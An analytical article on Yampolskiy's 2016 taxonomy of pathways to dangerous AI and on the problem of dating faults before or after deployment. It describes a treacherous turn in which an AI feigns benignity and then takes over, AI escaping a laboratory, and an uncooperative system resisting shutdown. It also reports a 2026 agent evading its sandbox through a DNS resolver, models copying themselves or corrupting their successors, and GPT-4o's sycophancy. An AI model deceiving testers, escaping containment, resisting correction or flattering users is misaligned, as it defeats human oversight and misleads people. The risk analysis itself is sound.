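# The 2016 Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI: Timing, Causes and Later Use

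## The 2016 paper and its eight pathways

The taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI classifies the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can become a threat to people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who directs the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, drew it up in 2015. It groups these ways by whether the system becomes dangerous before or after it goes into use, and by which of four causes is responsible: deliberate human action, human error, the system's environment, or changes the system makes to itself. The eight resulting combinations, or pathways, are labeled a to h.

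At the time, most work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, concerned design mistakes by well-meaning developers. Yampolskiy wanted a broader taxonomy that included sabotage, hacking and cosmic rays, and he also used it to argue that deliberately malevolent design is the gravest danger.

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) appeared on the preprint server arXiv in November 2015. The six-page workshop version, *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (2016), is in the proceedings of the second International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, held in Phoenix, Arizona, on 12 and 13 February 2016 as part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, paid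 for part of the work. According to the institute's grant page, *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence*, the grant was $100,000 and the primary investigator was Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). In GCRI's announcement, *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, Baum names Tony Barrett and Yampolskiy as the other team members, and Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as the sources of the money.

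Yampolskiy asks "How did AI become hazardous?" because anyone who has to deal with a dangerous system needs to understand how it got that way. He accepts that the usual story in films and novels, in which a machine becomes self-aware, rebels and decides to destroy humanity, could happen, but calls it "probably the least likely path".

He takes the notion of a hazard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an artificial intelligence hazard as a computer-related risk in which the threat comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the particular actuators (motors, weapons, anything that acts on the physical world) the system can use at the start. Bostrom contrasts this with a robot hazard, which derives substantially from what a machine can physically do, as with an autonomous vehicle full of explosive missiles that it can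 launch on its own initiative. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than humans, might have only a text link to its human gatekeepers and still hack or talk its way out, then persuade people to act for it or take control of robots. Bostrom adds that a program would have to be very advanced before its own ingenuity posed a significant threat.

Bostrom's definition is much narrower than what Yampolskiy goes on to classify. Robot soldiers and drones appear under pathway a, though many of these are robot hazards in Bostrom's terms, since a drone can kill with very simple software. At the mild end, Yampolskiy includes the loss of jobs to machines and swearing by IBM's question-answering system Watson. He places AI systems on a spectrum from completely benign to completely evil, with most somewhere in the middle, and notes that communities with different moral codes will disagree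 about which systems are safe. He therefore introduces the subject with Bostrom's definition but doesn't keep strictly to it, and his table sets no minimum level of danger. He comes close to admitting this difficulty in a sentence that appears in the workshop version but not in the preprint. It describes deciding what is a "malevolent AI" (his term for AI that is dangerous to people, most often because someone made it so) and what is merely a somewhat more effective weapon as an important problem.

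### The table and its two kinds of cause

Yampolskiy's table contains only the eight letters, and he gives the cases in the text that follows. The version below adds a shortened case from his text beside each letter.

| | On purpose (external cause) | By mistake (external cause) | Environment (external cause) | Independently (internal cause) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a: a programmer or tester sabotages the software during development | c: designers give the system goals that do not match human values | e: researchers extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | g: a "seed" AI improves itself and begins to pursue goals of its own |
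| Post-deployment | b: a hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer | d: the system mishears a spoken command and acts on it | f: a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | h: the system pretends to be benign for years, then takes over |

In b, the hacker changes a plus to a minus in the fitness function, the formula that scores the system's performance, and the system then tries to produce as many cancer cases as possible. The case in h is what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which the AI passes every relevant test because it is waiting for its chance.

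Yampolskiy calls a cause internal if it is a self-modification that originates in the system itself, and external otherwise. He divides external causes into deliberate actions, side effects of poor design, and miscellaneous cases related to the system's surroundings.

The taxonomy classifies a system by how it became dangerous, not by whether a person or a machine caused the harm. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal to disastrous lengths without ever changing its own code belongs under "by mistake", because the fault lies in its design, even though nobody ordered the disaster and the system's own actions produced it. If the same system had become dangerous by rewriting itself, it would belong in the last column.

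Even then, the designers play a part, because someone had to build a system that could rewrite itself. Yampolskiy lists under c the failure to make a system cooperative with the people who maintain it, and he thinks designers can avoid this failure only if, among other things, they build the system to be stable while it improves itself. A self-improving AI that goes wrong could therefore fall under c as well as g or h. The choice depends on how far back one traces the cause, and the definition of an internal cause gives no stopping point.

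The four columns also combine two distinctions, one about intent ("on purpose" or "by mistake") and one about where the cause is located ("environment" or "independently"). The MIT AI Risk Repository, a later database of published AI risks, treats such distinctions as separate variables.

### Cases that fit more than one cell

Yampolskiy attaches two cautions to his table. He writes that the division between the rows is "not so clear-cut" in reality, because problematic properties may enter a system both before and after deployment. He never defines deployment, which makes the rows even harder to apply. In his conclusions, he adds that most types of reported problem fit several categories, and that he has listed each in the one where it is most likely to occur.

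Bad training data shows why this second caution matters. The 2015 text puts deliberately feeding an AI wrong or unsafe data under pathway a. It puts Watson's swearing, which Yampolskiy also attributes to learning from bad data, under h, with the problems of advanced self-improving systems. Yampolskiy's lecture slides *Future of AI, Safety & Security* (2023) call "bad data" an engineering mistake, which puts it under c or d. Each placement makes some sense, because the same flaw in a finished product could come from a company scraping its data carelessly, a saboteur poisoning it, or a system gathering it unsupervised.

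The taxonomy also splits emotion across several pathways. Machines that engineers have taught to respond emotionally come under pathway c, emotions that emerge during self-improvement under g, and an AI that evolves an emotional module and starts robbing the rich to give to the poor under h. An upload, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, comes under "by mistake" if the brain was human and under "environment" if it belonged to an animal.

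A scheme of exclusive classes would need a rule that led two people to put the same incident in the same cell. Yampolskiy's rule is to choose the most likely cell, but he gives no way to determine it beyond his own judgement, so someone who judged differently could move a case without breaking any rule. He is candid about this and accurately describes the paper as "essentially a classified list of ways an AI system could become a problem". The letters sort examples so that readers can find them and notice the neglected ones, and overlap does little harm for that purpose.

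Overlap does matter when adding up the cells' probabilities. Let P(a) be the chance that sabotage during development makes a certain system dangerous, and P(c) the chance that a design error does. A system can suffer from both, so the chance of at least one is P(a) + P(c) − P(a and c). The subtraction is needed because P(a) + P(c) counts the cases with both twice. With eight cells there are many such corrections, and nothing in the table helps to estimate them.

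### Likelihood in words

Yampolskiy gives verbal estimates of the likelihood of different things, but no numerical probability for any of the eight pathways. He calls it "highly unlikely", though not impossible, that a flipped bit would turn a friendly system unfriendly. He considers direct design or evolution the most likely way for people to obtain advanced software, which makes the ready-made alien AI of pathway e a remote possibility. One of the most likely routes to superintelligence, in his view, is growing a seed AI by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the gain to improve itself further.

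That last estimate is in some tension with his opening remark about films, which treats the rebellion of a self-aware machine as the least likely path to danger. Under g, he warns that a self-improving system may become self-aware and free-willed and pursue its own goals to the detriment of humanity, and he considers self-improvement among the most likely ways of getting a superintelligence. Both claims can hold if superintelligence is itself unlikely or if few self-improving systems take that turn, but he does not say which he has in mind. In an October 2016 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) restated the ranking more firmly, though again without figures, saying that deliberate actions, poor design and the surroundings are all "much more likely" reasons for danger than the rebellion of popular fiction.

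The lack of numbers is a little surprising given the grant. The Future of Life Institute funded a project to model the steps by which people might build superintelligence, estimate how likely each step was and when it might occur, and calculate how much various safety measures would help. A profile on the institute's website, Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (2016), lists the taxonomy as one of the project's two publications up to that September. The taxonomy could contribute to the estimates only as a preliminary inventory of what a model might have to include.

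The two other members of the team published something nearer to the plan. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a type of diagram familiar from the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. It starts from an unwanted outcome and works downwards through the events that would have to combine to bring it about. Their outcome is a global catastrophe at the hands of a superintelligence that arose by recursive self-improvement, and in the upper part of the tree six conditions must all hold:

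1. Superintelligence by this route is possible.
2. Someone creates the seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If any one of the six is missing, there is no catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum also leave out numbers, because many of the quantities are highly uncertain, and treat each condition as simply true or false. But one could add probabilities to their fault tree. If the conditions are C1 to C6, the probability of the catastrophe is P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2), and so on to the sixth. A measure that halved one factor without changing the others would halve that probability. Yampolskiy's table doesn't allow this calculation, because its cells are alternative and overlapping origins of danger. However, the fault tree covers only one kind of catastrophe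 from one kind of AI, so it doesn't address a misheard command or a hacked military robot.

### Forerunners and later versions

Yampolskiy wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, his paper was the first to systematically classify the types of pathway that lead to malevolent AI. He named two earlier efforts of a different kind.

*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) surveys eleven "meta-rules", top-level goals that a designer might give to a very powerful autonomous AI, in rough order of increasing risk. The list starts with preserving and spreading life and culture throughout the universe and ends with maximizing capital. Goals that sound harmless can still be dangerous. An AI that sought only wisdom might torture people to measure their tolerance of pain, and one that sought only to produce energy might turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace. Even an AI with the goal of preserving and spreading life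 and culture might "decimate humans" if they threatened the biosphere.

Özkural is an unlikely source of support for a paper on dangerous AI, since he rejects the claim that misprogrammed AI poses an existential risk. He argues that the claim depends on a long chain of assumptions, each doubtful and very improbable in combination, such as that an AI must be an autonomous agent or that it could improve itself explosively in a single laboratory. He thinks people should worry instead about those who will use robots for "their evil deeds", which is close to Yampolskiy's own view of the greatest danger.

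The other forerunner was a pair of maps that Alexey Turchin, a writer on human extinction, published in July 2015. Turchin's map of AI failures groups them by the AI's stage of growth, which may be before it starts to improve itself, during its take-off, when it is breaking out of its initial confinement, or after it has taken over the world and begun to carry out its goals. The map also includes AIs that halt late in their development, perhaps because they have concluded that any set of goals is arbitrary. Turchin expected a malicious goal to appear before self-improvement, which would leave people a short time when the AI already had bad goals but could not yet hide them well. Yampolskiy took several cases from Turchin, including an AI that builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal (pathway d) and one whose internal modules conflict over sub-goals (pathway h).

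The table sorted dangers by their origin, which neither predecessor had done. For example, the last goal on Özkural's list is maximizing capital. A criminal might build an AI with this goal knowing that it would ruin people (a), a hacker might install the goal in a harmless system after its release (b), or a well-meaning firm might choose it without thinking through the consequences (c). The goal, and perhaps the damage, would be the same in each case, but background checks on programmers would be some help against the criminal or a saboteur on the staff and no help against the firm's honest error.

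Yampolskiy has kept the scheme largely unchanged. In the 2023 slides, he repeats the four causes and the eight letters, but changes "by mistake" to "engineering mistakes" and explains "independently" as a "runaway self-improvement process". The paper then became chapter 7, "Pathways to Danger", of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which keeps the eight headings in their original order, from "On Purpose – Pre-Deployment" to "Independently – Post-Deployment".

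## Before or after deployment

The table's rows sort cases by when the fault entered the system. Yampolskiy writes of two stages, before and after deployment, at which a system "can acquire its undesirable properties". A case belongs in the upper row if the fault entered before deployment, however long it goes unnoticed.

His own list of mistakes after deployment, pathway d, doesn't keep to this rule. It begins with the bugs, design mistakes and misaligned goals that a deployed system "may still contain", which means they were there before deployment. He also lists bugs and misaligned goals under pathway c, mistakes before deployment. Other entries under d fit the rule better. For example, a user may give a command that looks obviously disastrous in retrospect, which can happen even if nobody made a mistake before deployment.

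Yampolskiy needs different criteria to fill c and d. According to its corner heading, the table sorts AI by how and when it became dangerous. A program that nobody runs is harmless, so perhaps a bug in it becomes dangerous only on the day of release, which would explain why bugs are in d. But a system whose goals disregard human safety is also harmless until somebody runs it, so the same reasoning would remove most of the entries from c.

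### Three dates for one fault

A flaw can enter a system, be noticed, and cause harm at different times, sometimes months apart. The system may be deployed between any two of these events.

Suppose a company is building a system to suggest doses of a medicine. In March an engineer merges records from two hospitals, one that weighs patients in pounds and one that uses kilograms, and forgets to convert the weights. The company releases the system in June. In July a pharmacist notices that the suggested dose for a small child is far too high and corrects it by hand. In September nobody notices a wrong dose, and a patient falls ill.

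| Reading of "when" | Date that counts | Stage | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the flaw entered | March | Pre-deployment | c |
| When the flaw showed | July | Post-deployment | d |
| When harm followed | September | Post-deployment | d |

The engineer's slip and the patient's illness are the same in every line of the table. If a tester had noticed an odd dose in May and the company had gone ahead anyway, the second line would change to c and the third would stay at d. If a volunteer in a trial had fallen ill in May, all three lines would be c. The classification of deliberate harm also depends on the reading. A saboteur who hides a trigger in the code in March and sets it off in September belongs under a by the first reading and b by the last.

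The three readings date a danger by when the flaw enters, when it shows or when it does harm. A flaw can't show or do harm before it exists, so if it enters after deployment, all three readings put the case in the lower, post-deployment row. They can differ only when the flaw enters before deployment. Switching from the date of origin to the date of harm can therefore move a case from the pre-deployment row to the post-deployment row, but never the other way. Anyone who classifies dangers by their harm will count at least as many post-deployment dangers as someone who classifies the same cases by their origin.

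No such rule connects S and H. Often the harm is the first sign that anything is wrong, and in the treacherous turn of pathway h, the AI plans it that way. The AI may well have had its bad goals before release, yet Yampolskiy puts the pathway in the lower row, which makes sense only if he classifies it by when the AI acts.

### An escape and a moving target

Two of the paper's cases are harder, because in them it isn't clear that deployment ever happens.

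Yampolskiy's category b, deliberate harm after deployment, includes an unsafe system that its makers keep in a secure laboratory for testing and never intend to deploy. Hackers or "machine rights fighters" help it escape, perhaps because they sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should be free. The system was already unsafe, and they changed only its location. If the case is classified by when the flaw entered, it belongs in the upper row (before deployment), under whatever made the system unsafe. Classifying it by when the harm occurs would put it in the lower row (after deployment) only if an escape counts as deployment, and in Yampolskiy's description nobody deployed the system.

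Yampolskiy seems to be thinking of the outcome, an unsafe AI "capable of affecting the real world". Deployment would then mean contact with the outside world, whether or not anybody decided on it. This placement makes sense for people guarding the laboratory, who need to think about intruders and can do little about the design, but it abandons the criterion the paper began with.

The other hard case is the self-improving system, the subject of pathways g and h. Yampolskiy concedes that the difference between before and after deployment is "very blurry" here. A system that keeps rewriting itself has no finished version, and it may be in use and under development at the same time. He suggests that it might make more sense to ask whether the system has reached advanced capabilities, meaning human-level intelligence or higher, and his section on pathway h covers systems that have.

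This replaces a date with a level of ability, and a system can reach one without the other. A superhuman system that has never left the laboratory would count as h, though it is pre-deployment in the ordinary sense, while a modest self-improving program on sale to the public would count as g. The bottom right-hand cell of the table is therefore defined differently from the others in its row. He also doesn't apply the substitute strictly. He puts the swearing of IBM's Watson under h, though Watson was not superhuman and, as far as he tells the reader, was not rewriting itself. The new line isn't obviously easier to draw than the old one, either, since a system may reach human level at different tasks at different times.

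### Use by end users

Applying the scheme to hundreds of cases required a definition of deployment. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used the 2016 table as their starting point for sorting risks by cause in *The AI Risk Repository*, the paper behind the MIT database. They noted that the definition was missing and counted a product as deployed when end users, rather than just its developers, are using it.

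That settles who has to be using the system, but not which of the three dates matters. Slattery and colleagues record the stage at which a source presents the risk "as occurring". Their example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by coding errors, which they date by when the flaw entered. Their example of a post-deployment risk is the misuse of AI for harmful purposes, which they date by when the harm happens. They also put a person who uses a language model to write fake political news under pathway b, although this use gives the model no new property. In practice, the classification depends on how the source words the risk. They would record a warning about muddled units in medical training data as a pre-deployment risk and a warning about patients getting the wrong dose as a post-deployment risk, even though both could refer to the same accident.

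They added a third option, "Other", for risks with no clear time and for those that occur both before and after deployment, such as generative models' heavy use of electricity and cooling water. This option covers Yampolskiy's warning that problems can enter at both stages. But they placed none of the risks from his own paper in it, presumably because they coded each risk as its author had presented it, and his headings name a stage for every case.

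Their definition works well for a product that a company builds, tests and then sells. The dosing system is clearly pre-deployment until June and post-deployment afterwards. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a different kind of product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

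The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, developers score them using reward signals, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

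The flaw entered the model before 24 April, but it is less clear when it first showed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had indicated before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company's pre-launch checks did not test for it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. No date can be given for any resulting harm, because OpenAI names mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior as concerns but does not report a particular injury.

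Even with a firm date for the flaw, the row depends on whether the system is the April update or GPT-4o as a whole, which the definition doesn't specify. If the system is the April update, the flaw entered before release and the case belongs under c. GPT-4o, however, had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had gone through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. If GPT-4o is the system, the case belongs under d, because end users had been using it for almost a year when the flaw entered.

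The launch date of OpenAI's April ChatGPT update is also an unclear dividing line between before and after deployment. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, and released it fully partly because they seemed to like it. They were end users, so by the MIT definition deployment had already begun during what the company regarded as a test. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that contributed to the update's flaw also came from people using ChatGPT, so data from after one deployment helped produce a flaw before the next.

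In a later version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories are a simplification, because developers now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles rather than in separate phases. For a model in such a cycle, "before deployment" has to mean before the deployment of a particular version. If a report doesn't name the version, readers can't tell which row of the taxonomy applies.

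### Harm before release

The problems with the GPT-4o update appeared after its release, but in September 2026 OpenAI had a problem with a model that the public had never used. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company was testing an AI agent's ability to search for information on 20 September. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. This one ran in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. However, it had access to a DNS resolver, the service that translates a web address into a computer's numerical address, and it found a way to send queries through this service to a public chatbot.

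OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and, for the second time in under three months, stopped training its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system with more simulated attacks.

By the MIT definition this is a pre-deployment case on every reading. Whatever made the agent look for a way round the restriction came from its training, the behavior appeared in a test, and no end user was involved. But the danger had already reached beyond the company, which the term "pre-deployment" does not suggest. The consequences of this incident seem to have been slight, but Kahn also reports that unreleased OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on outside organizations earlier in the year. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar problem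 at Meta, where a model still in development hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its environment and left it with internet access.

The dosing example assumed that release comes before harm, which is natural for a system that can only give advice when asked. An agent that can act over a network may cause harm before it is released. All three readings then put the case in the upper row, but the row doesn't show who was exposed.

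The laboratory escape suggests a broader meaning of deployment, as contact with the outside world. That meaning would put these cases in the lower row, but it would also mean, awkwardly, that OpenAI deployed a model on 20 September without knowing it. Deployment depends on the developer's decision to release under the MIT definition, and on the exposure of other people under the broader one. In 2016 it was reasonable to expect the release and the exposure to happen at about the same time.

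### Models that only staff use

A company's own employees now work with a model for a long period between sandbox testing and public release. The MIT definition is unclear about these employees. An accountant at an AI company who checks invoices with an unreleased model did not develop it, though her employer did, and whether she is an end user depends on whether the term refers to individuals or firms.

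Internal use would matter little if it were brief or if the internal models resembled the public ones. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* calculates the gap between internal and public models at Anthropic, another leading developer, from a chart by the evaluation organization METR. The chart dates each internal model from the day most of the company's employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capability index called AECI. The average covers only one company and seven months, and points on an index don't translate easily into danger, but it does mean that staff regularly had stronger models than customers had.

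Internal use, like release, can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Its persistence helped it with hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Before any customers had the model, the company let a limited number of staff use it, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and paused access.

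Some of the possible harms could occur before a model has any customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers', setting up an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company or trying to corrupt its successor. Outside testers have often seen only the final version shortly before its release, which would be too late to prevent either. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It does such testing itself and so has an interest in the answer, but the point about timing holds regardless.

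Developers have begun to treat internal use as a separate stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise treats monitoring training and monitoring internal deployment as separate tasks.

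OpenAI has also moved some of its checks to before a model is finished. In August 2026, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The company aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI set these rules for itself, and wrote several of them after its own containment had failed.

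California law has moved in the same direction. Senate Bill 53, mentioned in METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. This excludes use by the developer's own staff, but the law separately requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues for safeguards that cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

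Critics who want firmer rules disagree about what to do with the interval. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers give an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact model) for each checkpoint (a version saved during training). Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Training that checkpoint further would not count as use. The post considers also delaying the next round of training but rejects the idea, partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

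Brinton would instead close the interval by allowing companies to use only models they have already released for internal research and development. If every company complied, the two-row table would be nearly adequate again, since staff would not be regularly using a model unknown to everyone else. The table would still not help classify the agent of 20 September, which was being tested rather than used.

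### Different people, different remedies

Despite its many exceptions, the division into two stages is worth keeping, mainly because different measures are available in each. Before release, the developer has the system and can repair the data, retrain it or decide not to sell it. After release, other people have it, and the useful measures are monitoring, a complaints process, customer warnings and a way to withdraw the product. In the dosing example, the company's engineers can check the units in March. By September they can no longer prevent the error, but a hospital that requires a pharmacist to approve each dose might still protect the patient.

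OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode included measures for both stages. As emergency measures after deployment, it changed the model's instructions and returned to the old version. Before future launches, it promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to run an additional trial with volunteer users. Both kinds of measures were needed because better tests could not have helped people already talking to the model that weekend, and having an old version to restore would not have replaced testing.

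A release is also a decision that somebody has to make on a particular day with the evidence available. In April 2025, OpenAI had favorable test results, but a few testers were uneasy. It chose to launch and later called that the wrong decision. Describing development as one unbroken cycle is more accurate, but it leaves out the point at which someone must decide whether to release.

Mistakes made before deployment can also be harder to correct. Yampolskiy expects an uncooperative system, one of the design mistakes under c, to protect itself from being modified or shut down, so a developer who makes that mistake may be unable to do either after release. This is a good reason to ask when a flaw entered, and to spend more effort on the pre-deployment row than a count of visible accidents would suggest.

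The same practical reasoning supports a third row when a company uses its own unreleased models. The people on hand are then employees and security staff, and the remedy is to cut off internal access, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. A firm that makes dosing software but doesn't use it doesn't need the extra row. The reasoning also doesn't favor one date over the others, because preventing the next accident depends on knowing when the flaw entered the system, and limiting the damage depends on knowing when it appeared and whom it reached. An incident report can give all three dates and note whether the system was in training, in use by staff or in public use at each.

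## Danger created on purpose

People can make an AI system dangerous on purpose, either before deployment (pathway a) or after it (pathway b). Yampolskiy takes these two pathways most seriously.

### Weapons, crime and sabotage

Yampolskiy begins his discussion of pathway a with ordinary malicious software, such as viruses, spyware and worms. This software does harm directly and can also sabotage the legitimate programs that run power stations, stock exchanges and traffic lights. He writes that if it ever became truly intelligent, the consequences would be "unquestionably disastrous".

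Yampolskiy thinks most AI made dangerous on purpose is military, because militaries fund a majority of AI researchers, though he cites no figures for this. His examples are robot soldiers, drones, and cyberweapons that break into networks and disrupt infrastructure. At the time, a person still had to approve a military drone's strike before it killed anyone. The technology did not require this approval, and he considered it a logistical limitation "that can be removed at any time". He cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants to prohibit weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval.

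Criminals might also build AI, partly to shield themselves from legal responsibility for what it does. Yampolskiy cites a January 2015 news story about a bot that Swiss authorities "arrested" for buying drugs and a fake passport. He suggests that similar software with even limited intelligence could run illegal markets, trade on inside information or cheat on taxes, and that better AI could commit practically any crime.

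In the remaining cases under pathway a, somebody interferes with a legitimate project. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the necessary access might alter the software to make it unsafe. Outside hackers, among whom Yampolskiy includes the group Anonymous and government intelligence agencies, might modify or steal the source code of an unfinished product. Somebody might also deliberately train the system on wrong or unsafe data, which security researchers call data poisoning.

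### Attacks on a finished system

Pathway b usually starts with a safe AI. Somebody might lie to it, or order it to do something illegal or dangerous. Yampolskiy expects companies to sell off-the-shelf AI to buyers who will "just add goals", and those buyers could add harmful ones.

Yampolskiy considers hacking more dangerous. A hacker could reverse the system's goal, as in the cancer example, or take control of the system for profit or to cause havoc. This would be especially dangerous if the system ran a military robot. The system might also catch a computer virus or a "cognitive (meme) virus", an idea that takes it over the way some cults take over their members. An AI that wanted to preserve itself, or cared deeply about a particular person, might give in to blackmail.

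### Building, corrupting and using

These examples include three different acts, which the table below separates.

| What the person does | Before deployment (a) | After deployment (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a harmful system | killer robots, criminal software, intelligent viruses | none |
| Corrupts a safe system | sabotage by staff, hacked source code, poisoned data | a reversed goal, a virus, lies that the system learns from |
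| Uses an unchanged system | theft of the source code | harmful orders, blackmail |

The cases in the last row don't show how the AI became dangerous, which is the paper's question. Ordering an AI to plan a burglary doesn't change the AI, which could have planned the same burglary a day earlier. The order explains why the burglary happened, but not how the AI came to be able and willing to help. That happened because its developers taught it to make plans and didn't teach it to refuse this one. In the 2016 scheme, this would be a design mistake (c), or no fault at all if nobody could have told the request from an honest one. The same reasoning applies to the writer of fake political news whom Slattery and colleagues put under b.

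Yampolskiy could reply that a goal is part of the system. An AI sold without goals does nothing until somebody supplies one, so a buyer who adds a harmful goal creates a new, dangerous system. This is reasonable for an agent that works on one instruction for months, but for a chatbot it would mean that the same model becomes dangerous and then safe again thousands of times a day as people type different requests.

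Lying to an AI could be either corruption or use, depending on whether the lie changes the system. It is corruption if the system learns from the lie and behaves differently afterwards, and only use if the system gives one bad answer and then carries on as before.

Background checks and limits on who may edit the code or data protect a system from tampering, but they don't stop a paying customer from using it to cause harm. The developer can prevent that only by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by monitoring how people use it. None of these measures affect someone who builds a harmful system from scratch.

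### Criminal models

Sellers on criminal forums advertise AI built for crime. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), mentions WormGPT and FraudGPT, which their sellers marketed for generating malware and phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). In November 2025 Google reported that the underground market for such tools had matured over the year, and new products have appeared since. The security company Trellix says that sellers market MessiahGPT to cybercriminals (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). Another security company, Sophos, says that Luciferus, a subscription service, can generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*).

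Many of the sellers probably haven't built a model. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers and criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones such as Google's own Gemini. The group found that Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a "bespoke" AI for cyberattacks, ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Gemini. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, cites experts who say that buyers on the dark web are overpaying for ordinary, safe models passed off as special hacking AI.

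In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialized for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). The products on criminal forums are weak evidence that such models have arrived. Xanthorox is hard to classify because its sellers built the toolkit for crime, which suggests category a (made dangerous on purpose before deployment), but used other companies' models inside it.

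Criminals can find many models without proper safeguards against harmful output among open models, which anyone can download and alter. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched the sharing platform Hugging Face for these "uncensored" models. They identified 11,598 among the 17,104 models they analyzed, and confirmed the result for all 84 they checked at random. Twenty-five of the uncensored models had more than a million downloads each.

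These figures show how available such models are, but not how often criminals use them. They include ordinary models whose makers never added safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had over 19 million downloads. Lin and colleagues found 52 applications running on uncensored models on the web and 229 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of those on GitHub offered uncensored chat, while some of the web applications helped with hacking or malicious code. They found only 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums.

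### Harm with unchanged models

The evidence about people who use commercial models without modifying them is more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In six of the cases, people tried to use its model Claude to develop conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen), according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

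*Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes how a Yemeni team relied on Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a test apparently failed, the team went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system for 25 million phones. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes an espionage campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defense organizations.

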